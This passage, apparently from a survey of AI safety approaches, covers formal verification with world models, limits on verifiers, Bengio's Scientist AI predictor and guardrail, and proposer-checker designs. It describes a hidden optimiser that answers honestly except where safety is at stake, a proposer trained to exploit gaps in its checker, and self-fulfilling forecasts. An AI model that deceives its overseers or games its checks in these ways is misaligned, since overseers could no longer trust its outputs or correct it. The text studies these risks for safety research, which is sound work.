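On a small scale, symbolic planners can already construct plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a safety specification, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues call them "self-verifying". Newer planners can also do this with probabilities.

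A system must be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. A reward that grows with every delivery doesn't qualify. The specification can also leave some options unranked. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car with a "rulebook" whose rules have only a pre-order, a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

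Critics usually object that hand-built models don't scale to open environments. Engineers can model an aircraft controller by hand, but the economy and human behaviour are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and propose that AI systems do most of the modelling and proving. Language models could write world models as probabilistic programs for people to audit, and learned provers could search for the proofs. A checker of a few hundred lines of code could then verify each proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

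The checker can confirm that a proof follows from the model, but not that the model matches the building. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. Then a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will also meet it in the real world with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000, so longer plans need much more accurate models.

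They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This reply is weaker, because an attacker may need to understand only one weakness, while a safety model has to cover every important way harm could occur. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that these assumptions are at least explicit in a world model.

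Two papers argue that verification has limits in principle. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe. Someone can build an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the algorithm labels that agent wrongly. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that more computing power can't remove the limits of a sound verification system, because some cases contain more information than its formal language can capture.

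These results show that no verifier can judge every agent correctly. They are less of a problem for a verifier that blocks any agent it can't prove safe. If such a verifier blocks the self-contradicting agent, the agent behaves safely, so the block is a false alarm. But the verifier may also block many good systems, which would make it less useful.

The practical difficulties are more pressing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research directions but says that formally sound world models remain hard to construct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents and finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually had correct syntax but often had the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a translation could give false assurance. Only runtime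 monitoring, which checks actions as an agent works, had demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the outlook is better for ordinary software, where AI coding agents could make formal verification cheap enough for wide use.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's alternative is to train a system to predict what will happen without giving it any preference about the outcome. In the 2025 proposal, a Scientist AI forms theories that explain its data and answers questions with probabilities. It could help scientists, assist research on safer AI, or act as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another agent's proposed action.

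*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training might keep an AI predictor from acquiring goals. One step is to separate what people say from what is true. If a sign says "this corridor is always clear", the training data record that someone wrote those words, and the Predictor estimates separately whether the corridor is clear. This should let it explain human goals and deceptions without imitating them.

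Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Suppose the robot's staff publish a forecast that the short corridor will be crowded, and everyone avoids it, so the forecast changes the outcome. If training graded forecasts by such outcomes, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues instead train on a fixed dataset and save any later observations for a separate training run.

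They call this property consequence-invariance. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with odds affected by the published prediction. The initial assumptions treat +5 and −5 alike, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't push the number towards +5 from both sides, because that would treat the two differently. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete.

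The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the Predictor estimates a 1 per cent chance of a broken vase if the system doesn't answer, and a 2 per cent chance if the system tells the robot that the short corridor is clear. Answering raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −3.89, or by about 0.70. If the threshold is 0.5, the system withholds the answer because the increase is above the threshold.

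The central result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Predictors fall into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is therefore at most R times C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training doesn't reward those errors. Both are arguments about plausibility, so the bound is only as convincing as they are.

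One objection is that a hidden optimiser could develop inside the Predictor and give honest answers except where safety is at stake. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would have to reveal its strategy in its explanations or keep up a pattern of false predictions that would put it at a disadvantage. But they acknowledge that some of the network's knowledge might be impossible to express in words, which would leave part of the problem unsolved.

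The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. If its designers list broken vases but forget injuries to staff, the guardrail may approve a route that hits a cleaner. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think theirs can be imperfect because they use it only in the guardrail, not to train the Predictor.

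The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that other people build around the Predictor. According to the 2025 proposal itself, someone could easily turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

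Scientist AI is attracting funding, but its safety case still lacks a complete algorithm for separating claims from facts. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports commitments of C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, so matching the leading companies may take much more money.

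### A trained proposer with a symbolic checker

Guaranteed Safe AI, AlphaProof and systems that use a symbolic program to check a language model's plans all combine a trained system that makes proposals with another program that accepts or rejects them. If the checker works, every accepted proposal meets the specification. The remaining risks come from what the specification omits and from how the trained system chooses among acceptable proposals.

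Suppose a language model proposes routes for the robot, and a checker accepts any that deliver the parcel and leave the vase intact. If twenty routes pass, the choice among them depends on the model's learned tendencies, because the checker doesn't rank them. The model might always choose a route that blocks the fire door, and the checker would still accept it. If the model also wrote the specification, the checker would only be testing whether the model's plans match the model's own account of what people wanted.

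*Containment Verification* (2026) shows how a correct proof can leave such gaps. It proves safety properties of a formal model of the software that controls an agent's actions, but the proof doesn't extend to the running Python program, its timing or its hardware. A model can also satisfy a specification that protects nothing. For example, "the robot stops whenever it detects a vase" is true of a model in which the robot never detects one. The paper's method covers only properties that someone can define in terms of the agent's actions and the system's state. Other properties, such as whether a permitted message is misleading, require work on the language model itself.

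Checking individual actions may not make the whole task safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely. If the robot's checker blocks the short corridor after the robot has picked up a patient's medicine, the robot won't break the vase, but the patient may still be waiting for the medicine.

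Training the proposer on the checker's decisions adds another risk, because it rewards the proposer for exploiting any gap it finds, as with NanoProof's false proofs. Developers can close known gaps with a stricter specification, but that may also block useful plans. They still have to test the proposer as they would any other trained agent to find out what it does within the limits of the specification.
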